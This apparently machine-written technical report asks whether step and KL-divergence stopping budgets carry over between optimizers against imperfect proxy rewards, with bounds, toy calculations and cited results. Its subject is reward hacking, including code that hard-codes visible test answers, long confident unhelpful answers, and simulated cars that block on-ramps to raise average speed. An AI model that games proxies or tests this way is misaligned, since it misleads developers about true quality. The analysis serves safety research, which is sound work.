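# Whether step or divergence budgets transfer across optimizers of different strength

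## What a stopping budget limits, and what makes an optimizer stronger

Early stopping means ending an AI system's training while its score is still rising. Developers do this because the score usually stands in for something that is expensive to measure. A company that wants helpful answers cannot pay people to grade every answer a language model writes during training, so it trains a second model, a reward model, to predict the grades. A company that wants working code runs a suite of tests. The reward model's output or the test results serve as the proxy reward, the number that training pushes up. The true reward is the quality the company wants, which the proxy measures imperfectly. Some behaviours, called exploits, score far above their true worth, such as code that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests, or long, confident answers that are unhelpful.

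During training against an imperfect proxy, true reward often rises with the proxy for a while, then flattens and falls while the proxy keeps rising. The falling stage is overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced this curve for language models by using a large reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure a "gold" reward at any point in training.

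Overoptimization resembles overfitting, the more familiar reason to stop early, but requires a different check. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overfitted model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, so applying the same metric to fresh data exposes the problem. An overoptimized model scores better on the proxy metric, even with fresh data. Because that metric was wrong from the start, using it to score a held-out set will not show where true reward peaked.

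A simple case shows exactly when true reward starts to fall. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that it accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are exploits. The proxy reward is $p$ and the true reward is $p(1-q)$. In a made-up example, $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.10$ early in training, which gives a true reward of 0.45. Later, $p = 0.80$ and $q = 0.20$ give 0.64, and later still, $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.50$ give 0.475. The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward rises and then falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give the general condition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*: true reward falls whenever $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, where dots mark rates of change. This means the loss from accepted answers turning into exploits outweighs the gain from more acceptances. They also prove that the training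 record, even with every prompt, output, verdict and gradient in it, has the same distribution whether or not the accepted answers include exploits, so deciding when to stop requires information from outside that record.

### Steps and nats

A stopping budget often comes from an earlier run in which someone measured true reward. The developer notes where it peaked and sets a limit there for later runs, in a unit that can be measured without access to true reward. A step budget limits the number of optimizer updates. A divergence budget limits how far the policy, meaning the model's probability distribution over outputs, may move from its starting point, the base policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe the divergence budget as the "consensus recipe" against overoptimization, and write $K^*$ for the budget beyond which true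 reward declines.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The fraction is the density ratio, which gives how many times likelier an output $y$ is under the new policy than under the base. The formula takes the logarithm of that ratio and averages it over the outputs the new policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A post by OpenAI on the mathematics of Goodhart's law gives a handy way to picture the scale: if the new policy is just the base policy restricted to some subset of outputs, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's base probability. Keeping only half of the outputs costs $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. Keeping one in a thousand costs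 6.91.

A language model's outputs are whole token sequences, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the common practice of estimating the divergence by summing token-level estimates along sampled sequences. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows much less divergence per token in a long agent transcript than in a one-paragraph summary.

One optimizer has a divergence that anyone can work out on paper. Best-of-n draws $n$ outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the base policy is at most

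$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $n = 8$ the formula gives $2.08 - 0.875 = 1.20$ nats. With $n = 1{,}000$ it gives $6.91 - 0.999 = 5.91$ nats, so 125 times as many draws produce less than five times the divergence. Researchers long treated the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is an upper bound. It is exact when scores never tie. Two copies of the same output count as a tie, so no single output can have appreciable probability. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, best-of-8 diverges from the base by 0.67 nats instead of 1.20, and no number of draws can raise the divergence above 0.69. The formula is probably close for long free-form answers at modest $n$, but it can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

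### How policy-gradient training works

Policy-gradient training is the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models and, unlike best-of-n, it changes the model's weights. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes the common procedure. The current model writes several outputs for each prompt in a batch, the outputs are scored, and the weights are adjusted to make outputs that score above a baseline more likely and the others less likely. The algorithms differ mostly in the details. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate network to estimate the baseline, and clips its objective to discourage any single update from moving the policy far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without this network and compares each output's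 score with the average for its group, meaning the other outputs for the same prompt.

Neither budget is as well defined in such a run as it sounds. A "step" in the DeepSeekMath algorithm covers one round of sampling, which can include several weight updates, and the learning rate and batch size are also free choices. Many recipes subtract a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, but this acts as a soft divergence budget only if the reference model stays fixed. The iterative version of GRPO replaces it with the current policy at the start of each round, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also updated its reference model periodically. The penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the policy, so the total distance from the base policy can grow without limit. A divergence budget in the sense used here requires keeping the original model and measuring against it.

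The divergence added per step isn't constant either. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw divergence grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the second hundred steps would add about three times as much divergence as the first hundred.

### Four meanings of "stronger"

People call an optimizer stronger for at least four reasons, and an optimizer can have any one of these strengths without the others.

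The simplest way for an optimizer to be stronger is to be faster. A faster optimizer changes the policy more per step, because of a higher learning rate, less noisy gradient estimates or more updates per batch. It may reach the same policies as a slower one in fewer steps.

An optimizer's aim is how much proxy reward it gains per nat of divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without changing either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. The OpenAI post says that "not all nats are equal" and that best-of-n gets more out of a small divergence than reinforcement learning does.

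An optimizer's strength also depends on search. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce behaviour that it samples, and if an exploit has probability $\rho$, a group of $M$ outputs contains it with probability $1-(1-\rho)^M$. If $\rho$ is 0.001, a group of 16 contains the exploit 1.6 percent of the time and a group of 64, the size used in DeepSeekMath, 6.2 percent. When every output in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from that group. So an optimizer with more samples per prompt, or with a method for trying unusual outputs, can find an exploit that another never samples, even if their learning rates are identical.

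The last is reach, the range of policies an optimizer can represent. Editing a prompt can produce only the behaviours that some prompt elicits, while retraining the weights can usually produce many more. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that if one class of policies contains another, the worst gap between proxy and true reward is at least as big in the larger class. In a worked example with five possible outputs, the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and true reward starts at 0.31. An optimizer free to choose any distribution over the five raises true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 and falls towards 0.10. A restricted family, a rough model of limited prompt editing, ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on the worst output.

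Restricting the policy family doesn't guarantee a good result, though. When Wahi switches to a proxy that overrates an output the base policy already produces half the time, the restricted family ends at 0.04. An optimizer that can represent more policies also won't necessarily find the bad ones, and its search can miss an exploit that a narrower method finds quickly.

### One exploit at two speeds

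In a toy case that isolates the effect of speed, an exploit starts with probability $\rho = 0.001$. Its log-odds, $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, start at −6.91 and reach zero when the exploit accounts for half of all outputs. Each training step adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and all other outputs keep their proportions to one another.

The fixed increment is an idealization, but it has some basis in theory. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes how natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how weights translate into probabilities, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of step size times value. If the exploit's advantage in value stays constant, its log-odds rise linearly. Heckel and colleagues derive the same S-shaped growth in probability for any rewarded behaviour when the weight on a prompt doesn't change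 with its success rate.

Let the slower optimizer add 0.05 per step and the faster one 0.1.

| | Slower optimizer | Faster optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds gained per step | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Steps until the exploit reaches one half | about 138 | about 69 |
| Exploit probability after 100 steps | 13% | 96% |
| KL divergence after 100 steps | 0.51 nats | 6.43 nats |
| KL divergence when the exploit reaches one half | 2.76 nats | 2.76 nats |

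One half is a natural threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses it to define hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the proxy, and finds that learning rate and the number of samples per prompt both affect when onset occurs. By that standard, a 100-step limit is safe for the slower optimizer, which it stops 38 steps before onset, but not for the faster one, which reaches onset 31 steps before the limit.

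The divergence at the crossing is $0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.999} = 3.11 - 0.35 = 2.76$ nats, regardless of step size. A limit of 2 nats would stop both optimizers at the same policy, where the exploit has a probability of 39 percent. The slower optimizer would reach it after about 129 steps and the faster after about 64. The limit works for both because they follow the same path of policies at different speeds. Any other quantity that depends only on the policy and rises steadily along that path, such as the proxy reward, would also work.

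Real algorithms depart from the fixed increment. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that the plain softmax gradient scales each action's update by its current probability, so a rare exploit grows much more slowly at first. GRPO's normalization has the opposite effect. In the idealized dynamics of Heckel and colleagues, log-odds rise about sixteen times as fast at probability 0.001 as at one half. These differences can change the step counts a great deal, but they don't change the 2.76 nats as long as only the exploit's share changes.

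Whether that condition holds depends on the optimizer's aim. Suppose the exploits are the top 0.1 percent of outputs by proxy score, no scores tie, and the optimizer is best-of-n. A budget of 2.76 nats then allows 42 draws, and the selected output is an exploit only 4 percent of the time. Raising that to one half takes 693 draws and 5.54 nats. The extra divergence comes from promoting ordinary outputs that happen to score well. A divergence budget therefore corrects for differences in speed but may not correct for differences in aim, and only measurement can show how much practical optimizers differ.

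### Whether a bound transfers, and whether a peak does

The question of whether a divergence budget transfers to a stronger optimizer can be about either a worst-case bound or a calibrated stopping point. A worst-case bound limits harm for every policy within the budget, whichever optimizer produced it. A calibrated stopping point is a budget somebody chose because a tested optimizer's true reward peaked there.

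In the toy case, no policy within 2.76 nats of the base can use the exploit more than half the time, because shifting probability only to the exploit reaches that rate with the least divergence. This worst-case bound holds for any optimizer, including best-of-n and policy gradients, since a stronger optimizer can only pick a different policy within the same limit. Now suppose a developer tests best-of-42, sees exploits in 4 percent of outputs, and records 2.76 nats as a safe distance. That is a calibration, and it describes only one way of using those 2.76 nats. An optimizer that shifts probability only to the exploit can reach 50 percent within the same limit, which the bound allows but which is more than twelve times the rate the developer observed.

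Step budgets do worse on the first question because a step has no fixed size. A step count gives a worst-case bound only when combined with a cap on how far each step can move the policy. Wahi similarly distinguishes two kinds of limits for prompt optimization: limits on the artifact, such as the number of edits, and limits on behaviour. A one-line edit can change a model's outputs more than a page of additions.

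The numbers that practitioners quote are mostly calibrations. The OpenAI post reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, which best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to match. That figure is specific to those reward models and that training method. A worst-case bound at 10 nats could still permit far more harm than anyone observed, and a better-aimed optimizer's true reward could peak at 5 nats.

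## Theory: what a divergence limit guarantees for every optimizer

To prove a worst-case bound, a developer needs a measured distance between the new policy and the base policy, plus some fact about the proxy's errors on the base policy's outputs. The developer can measure distance in several ways, and two limits that sound equally strict can differ enormously in what they allow.

### How common an exploit can become

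Take any set of outputs, such as all the exploits, with probability $\rho$ under the base policy and $p$ under the new one. Sorting outputs into two bins, exploit and non-exploit, can only lower the KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. So every policy within $K$ nats of the base satisfies

$$p\log\frac{p}{\rho}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\rho}\le K.$$

This is the formula behind the 2.76 nats in the two-speed example. A looser version is easier to use: $p \le (K+\log 2)/\log(1/\rho)$. The base probability enters only through its logarithm, so making an exploit a thousand times rarer lowers the limit surprisingly little. At 10 nats, roughly the peak for summarization in OpenAI's post, an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million outputs can rise to 76 percent of outputs, and one that it produces once in a billion can rise to 52 percent. At 2 nats, the figures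 are 18 and 11 percent.

A policy that scales up only the exploits reaches these limits exactly, as in the two-speed example, so tightening them requires knowing more about the optimizer or the proxy.

### How far the average error can shift

Let $e(y)$ be an output's proxy reward minus its true reward. If $e$ always lies in an interval of width $M$, Wahi shows that moving $K$ nats from the base policy changes its average by at most

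$$M\sqrt{K/2}.$$

The proof uses the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. If a quantity has range $M$, its averages under the two policies differ by at most $M$ times this distance. Pinsker's inequality shows that the distance is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$.

This bound is uninformative at 2 nats and above, because the square root reaches 1 and the average error can't move by more than its whole range. Limiting the shift to a tenth of the range with this bound requires a budget of 0.02 nats, while best-of-2 can already use 0.19. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is sharper at large divergences, replaces $\sqrt{K/2}$ with $\sqrt{1-e^{-K}}$. This stays below 1 but is already 0.93 at 2 nats.

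A better bound uses the tails of the error instead of its range. A quantity is sub-gaussian with scale $\sigma$ if its extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, or rarer. For such a quantity, no policy within $K$ nats can raise the average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies this to rewards and points out that a better alignment algorithm can't improve on the $\sqrt{K}$ dependence. The same inequality applies to proxy error. If $\sigma$ is 5 percent of the error's range, the average error can rise by at most about 22 percent of the range at 10 nats, where Pinsker's bound gives no useful limit. The weak point is the assumption about tails, which concerns outputs so rare that a developer has probably never seen one. If the error is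 heavy-tailed, a small divergence can allow a very large error.

Another option is to change the distance. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]-1.$$

(Some papers halve it.) KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. An output that has become a thousand times more likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the chi-squared average.

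The change in average error equals the base policy's average of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)(e-\bar e)$, where $\bar e$ is the mean error under the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the ordinary standard deviation of the error over base outputs. No assumption about range or tails is necessary beyond a finite variance, and a developer can estimate $\sigma_e$ by having people grade a random sample of base outputs. The same argument limits an exploit's probability to $\rho+\sqrt{\chi^2\rho(1-\rho)}$. Rarity now helps through a square root, which is far better than a logarithm.

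### Capping the density ratio

The simplest limit is a cap on the density ratio. If no output becomes more than $c$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, then no set of outputs does either, and the average of any non-negative loss rises by at most a factor of $c$.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is an agent designed around this cap. It ranks its options by the proxy, keeps the top-scoring slice that makes up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability, and samples from that slice in the base policy's proportions. Each option in the slice becomes $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the base policy imitates human traders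 and causes a crash in one decision out of a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would cause a crash in at most one decision out of 100,000, even if its designer didn't know which trades were dangerous.

Best-of-n has the same property with $c=n$. It can return an output only if that output is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the output's base probability. The exact best-of-n distribution that Beirami and colleagues derive gives the same cap. So the number of draws alone gives a worst-case bound, without measuring a divergence.

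The three kinds of limit are easiest to compare on a single policy. When no scores tie, best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 3.27 and a density ratio of at most 8. The chi-squared figure comes from the formula $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ for best-of-n. Mroueh shows how to derive such limits for a family of divergences by comparing best-of-n with the maximum of $n$ exponential random variables. Suppose a developer adopts one of these figures as the limit, and another optimizer uses all of it on a single exploit.

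| Limit | Highest share of an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 | Highest share of an exploit that starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1.20 nats | 26% | 11% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 3.27 | 5.8% | 0.18% |
| Density ratio of 8 | 0.8% | 0.0008% |

Best-of-8 passes all three limits. For the rarer exploit, the first limit also allows policies that are more than ten thousand times worse than any the third allows.

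The cap has to cover everything the policy does in an episode. If an agent makes 20 decisions and each can be up to twice as likely as under the base policy, the full transcript can be up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely.

Soft best-of-n keeps a cap in place even when the number of draws has no limit. It draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random with weights $\exp(\lambda\hat R)$, where $\hat R$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for proxy scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$, its KL divergence is at most

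$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda R_{\max}}}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm also caps the density ratio, and it approaches $e^{\lambda R_{\max}}$ as $n$ grows. With $\lambda R_{\max}=2$, sampling can never make an output more than 7.4 times as likely. Aminian and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model, using a language-model judge as a substitute for true reward. They found that ordinary best-of-n got worse at large $n$ when a weak reward model scored the outputs, and that soft selection reduced the damage. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n is the better choice when the proxy has no errors, so the right $\lambda$ depends on how good the proxy is.

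### Farther isn't always worse

Wahi puts bounds like these into one framework. Let the proxy gap $g(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward minus the average true reward under policy $\pi$, and let $d(\pi,\pi_0)$ be the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the base policy $\pi_0$. Suppose a non-decreasing function $\varepsilon$, an "error envelope", satisfies $|g(\pi)|\le\varepsilon(d(\pi,\pi_0))$ for every policy under comparison. Then any optimizer that stays within divergence $D$ of the base has a proxy gap of at most $\varepsilon(D)$. Pinsker's bound gives one such envelope when the error has a limited range.

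An optimizer that can move farther from the base policy can still have a smaller maximum gap between proxy and true reward, as an example with three outputs shows. The base policy gives each output probability 1/3, every true reward is 0, and the proxy wrongly gives the second output a score of 1. One optimizer can stay at the base or move to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which is 0.280 nats away. The other can stay or move to (0.333, 0.4, 0.267), which is 0.013 nats away. The first optimizer's gap is largest, at 1/3, when it stays at the base, because moving lowers the probability of the overrated output. The second optimizer's gap reaches 0.4, although it moves only about a twentieth as far.

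The worst gaps of two optimizers can be ordered when one's policy class contains the other's, but containment is hard to establish for real methods such as prompt editing and fine-tuning.

Under this framework, a few well-behaved runs can't establish an envelope, because an envelope has to cover every policy at a given distance and a training run visits only the policies along one path. A PPO run's curve of proxy error against divergence is therefore a calibration, even if it is smooth.

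### One budget, two proxies

In Wahi's five-output example, a calibrated budget transfers well, but the same budget fails after a small change to the proxy. The inputs below and the three optimizers come from Wahi. The divergences and the altered proxy were derived from those inputs for this report.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
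| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The first optimizer is best-of-n. The second, exponential tilting, multiplies each output's base probability by $\exp(\lambda\hat R)$ and rescales, which exactly maximizes proxy reward under a KL penalty. The third, the restricted stand-in for prompt editing, tilts along a fixed feature of the outputs instead of the proxy.

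The three peaks in true reward lie at similar distances from the base. Best-of-n peaks at a true reward of 0.680 when $n=8$, at 1.11 nats. Tilting peaks at about 1.16 nats, and the restricted family peaks at about 1.03 nats with a true reward of about 0.61. A developer who found the best-of-n peak and stopped the other two at 1.11 nats would lose less than 0.001 of true reward compared with stopping each at its own peak.

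If output e's proxy reward rises from 1 to 10 and nothing else changes, best-of-8 gives exactly the same policy as before, because it uses only the ranking and e already ranked first. Its true reward is still 0.680. Tilting, however, depends on the size of the score. At the same 1.11 nats, it puts about 33 percent of its probability on e, and true reward is about 0.275, below the base policy's 0.3085. True reward under tilting now peaks at about 0.07 nats, where it is only 0.324. A budget chosen using best-of-n is therefore more than fifteen times too large for tilting.

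The worst-case bound held throughout, and only the calibration failed. At 1.11 nats the event formula allows a probability of about 33 percent on e, and tilting nearly reached that limit. A fixed penalty would have failed by more. At the tilting strength that was best for the original proxy ($\lambda$ of about 6), tilting toward the altered proxy puts practically all the probability on e, and the resulting distribution is 5.3 nats from the base.

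The two policies differ in chi-squared, which is about 3 for best-of-8 and about 21 for the tilted policy. If the developer had used best-of-8's value as the budget, tilting would have had to stop at about 0.30 nats, with 13 percent on e and a true reward of 0.315. That reward is above the base policy's, but it comes after tilting's peak, so a chi-squared budget doesn't give the ideal stopping point either.

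The error bounds hold, as the theory predicts. From the base policy to best-of-8 with the original proxy, the average error rises by 0.105, which is below both the chi-squared bound of 0.216 and Pinsker's bound of 0.745. Tilting with the altered proxy raises the average error by 3.19, just under the chi-squared bound of 3.23, so an optimizer that follows the error can get very close to the worst case.

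How much this matters in practice depends on which idealized optimizer real training resembles. Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty optimizes toward the tilted policy, but real runs may stop well short of it and rescale or clip the rewards. Measurements are needed to determine whether best-of-n and PPO differ this much at equal KL.

### A guarantee from correlation

The bounds so far limit how much worse the proxy can get. A developer would rather have a bound showing that true reward has gone up, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove one in *Correlated Proxies*. They start by observing that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour. In their traffic simulation, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two go together under normal driving. But optimizing speed teaches the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so highway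 traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Let $r>0$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Write $\Delta\hat R$ and $\Delta R$ for the changes in average proxy and true reward since the start, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base. Then for any policy that doesn't do things the base policy never does,

$$\Delta R\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\hat R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

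If the proxy gain exceeds the square root, true reward has improved, regardless of which optimizer was used. Unlike a calibrated budget, this condition uses the proxy gain as well as the distance.

Wahi's five outputs can be used to test the inequality. With the original proxy, $r$ is 0.93, and the inequality guarantees that best-of-8 improves true reward by at least 0.298. The actual improvement is 0.371. With the altered proxy, $r$ drops to 0.37, and the inequality gives no guarantee for either the tilted policy or best-of-8. That is correct for the tilted policy, which is worse than the base, but best-of-8 is as good as before, so requiring a guarantee would rule out a good optimizer along with the bad one.

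The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of $r$. In the altered example, a developer who grades 100 base outputs has a 61 percent chance of never seeing e. The correlation across the other four outputs is about 0.95, and using that value for $r$ would make the inequality wrongly imply a large improvement for the tilted policy. The bound can account for rare, badly overrated outputs only after someone has found them.

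For agents that act over many steps, the choice of what to compare matters as much as the choice of divergence. Penalties in language-model training usually compare action distributions, which describe what each policy would do in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that each policy encounters. In their simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has an action distribution close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but differ for agents that use tools or hold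 long conversations.

Their experiments compared the penalties in five environments, with five random seeds each. In the insulin simulation (scores in thousands, higher is better), the base policy scored −72.6 and training without a penalty scored −599. Penalties on action distributions scored −74.8 with chi-squared and −73.4 with KL, no better than the base policy, while penalties on state-action occupancy scored −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL. Most of the benefit there therefore came from comparing occupancy, and little came from using chi-squared instead of KL. In training a language model on human preferences, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. KL had the highest median in the pandemic simulation. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so they show what each penalty can do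 when tuned well, but are weaker evidence of whether a strength chosen in advance would carry over.

### Why a KL penalty leaves the ratio loose

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues against KL using the density ratio, which is an output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and training subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's ratio can reach about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. Adding a chi-squared term to the penalty limits the ratio to about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, these limits are roughly 485 million and 21, up to constant factors.

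They illustrate the difference with a small problem. The base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two risky answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of labelled comparisons available for learning the reward. There is a fair chance that the data contain neither risky answer, and then the learned reward may rank them in the wrong order. If it does, with $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1/(2\log n)$, about 0.07, the KL-penalized policy raises the probability of the worthless answer from 0.05 percent to about 50 percent. A smaller $\beta$ makes this worse, and a larger one keeps the policy too close to the base to do well. With the chi-squared term and $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the probability of the worthless answer is at most about 3 percent.

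Their experiment compared the chi-squared method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers and has the same KL-penalized target. Both trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. At $\beta=0.05$, after one pass through the data, the chi-squared method won 56.5 percent of comparisons with the baseline and DPO won 55.8 percent, which is no real difference. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0 and 38.0 percent. At $\beta=0.005$ and one pass, they were 50.6 and 14.7 percent. The chi-squared method's win rate fell much less than DPO's when the penalty was badly chosen or training ran longer. The method also stayed closer to the base policy in KL at the same $\beta$, so we can't tell from this experiment which does better at the same KL from the base policy.

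Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to search in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on base outputs. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as $1/n$, because more draws make it likelier that a good output is available. The second grows as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, because best-of-n lets density ratios rise to $n$. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term reaches the whole scale at $n=100$. They also construct cases where the shortfall grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof can't remove the second term.

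Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each output a weight that grows linearly with its proxy score above a threshold, and no weight below it. These weights exactly maximize proxy reward under a chi-squared penalty. They keep density ratios below about $R_{\max}/\beta$ however many outputs the algorithm draws. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large $n$, so someone can draw more samples later without working out a new stopping point. This is the closest result here to a budget that still works with a stronger optimizer, although "stronger" means only more samples from the same base policy. True reward may still fall somewhat as $n$ grows if it started above the guaranteed level.

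### What the tighter limits cost

A limit that stops a rare exploit from spreading also stops a rare skill from spreading, because the bound is the same whether or not the behavior is wanted. Under a chi-squared limit of 3.27, a correct solution that the base policy finds once in a thousand attempts can't reach more than 5.8 percent of outputs. This severely restricts a developer whose goal is to turn rare successes into reliable ones.

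The divergences used in practice are also far too large for the guarantees to be informative. Chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^K-1$, where $K$ is the KL divergence, so a policy at 10 nats has a chi-squared of at least 22,000 and an error bound of at least 148 times $\sigma_e$. To guarantee a shift in error of at most 0.2 when $\sigma_e$ is 0.1, a developer must keep chi-squared at or below 4, which requires stopping by 1.6 nats.

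Long outputs make this worse, because harmless changes in style also use up the budget. KL divergence adds up across independent parts of an output, but $1+\chi^2$ multiplies. A stylistic shift that raises $1+\chi^2$ by 1 percent per token raises it about 21,000-fold over 1,000 tokens.

The divergence is also harder to measure. If a policy produces an exploit in one output out of a thousand, a million times as often as the base policy does, that exploit adds 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. A sample of 500 outputs has a 61 percent chance of missing it. Occupancy measures have no closed formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its output. A limit on that estimate is only as reliable as the network, which has to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training.

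A developer using inference-time pessimism has to choose $\beta$, but the best value depends on the reward model's error and on how well the base policy covers good answers, and the developer may know neither. The method can also need more samples than best-of-n. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, with a reward-model error of 0.001, it needs on the order of 1,000 samples, compared with about 100 for well-tuned best-of-n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

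## Theory: how much exploitation fits within a small divergence

Most developers still set their budgets in KL divergence, and even a budget far below 10 nats can allow severe exploitation. One reason is the tails of the proxy's error distribution, and another is how the base policy learned its behaviour.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Stock returns and incomes are standard examples. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a KL budget does not limit the average proxy reward a policy can reach. For any target score $M$ and any budget $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, some policy within $\varepsilon$ nats of the base has an average proxy reward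 above $M$.

The proof builds the policy. Pick a high threshold $t$, and let $\bar F(t)$ be the base probability of scoring above it. Scale those outputs up until they make up a share $c/t$ of everything the policy produces, and scale the rest down to make room. Each promoted output scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

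Raising $t$ makes the promoted outputs rarer under the base policy, so the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the divergence levels off at a positive constant.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with mean 0, standard deviation 1.7, and a tail that thins out as $1/t^3$. Setting $c=10$ gives the policies below. The last column shows the most any policy could gain at the same divergence if the errors were normal with the same standard deviation.

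| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.12 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.000033 | 0.014 |

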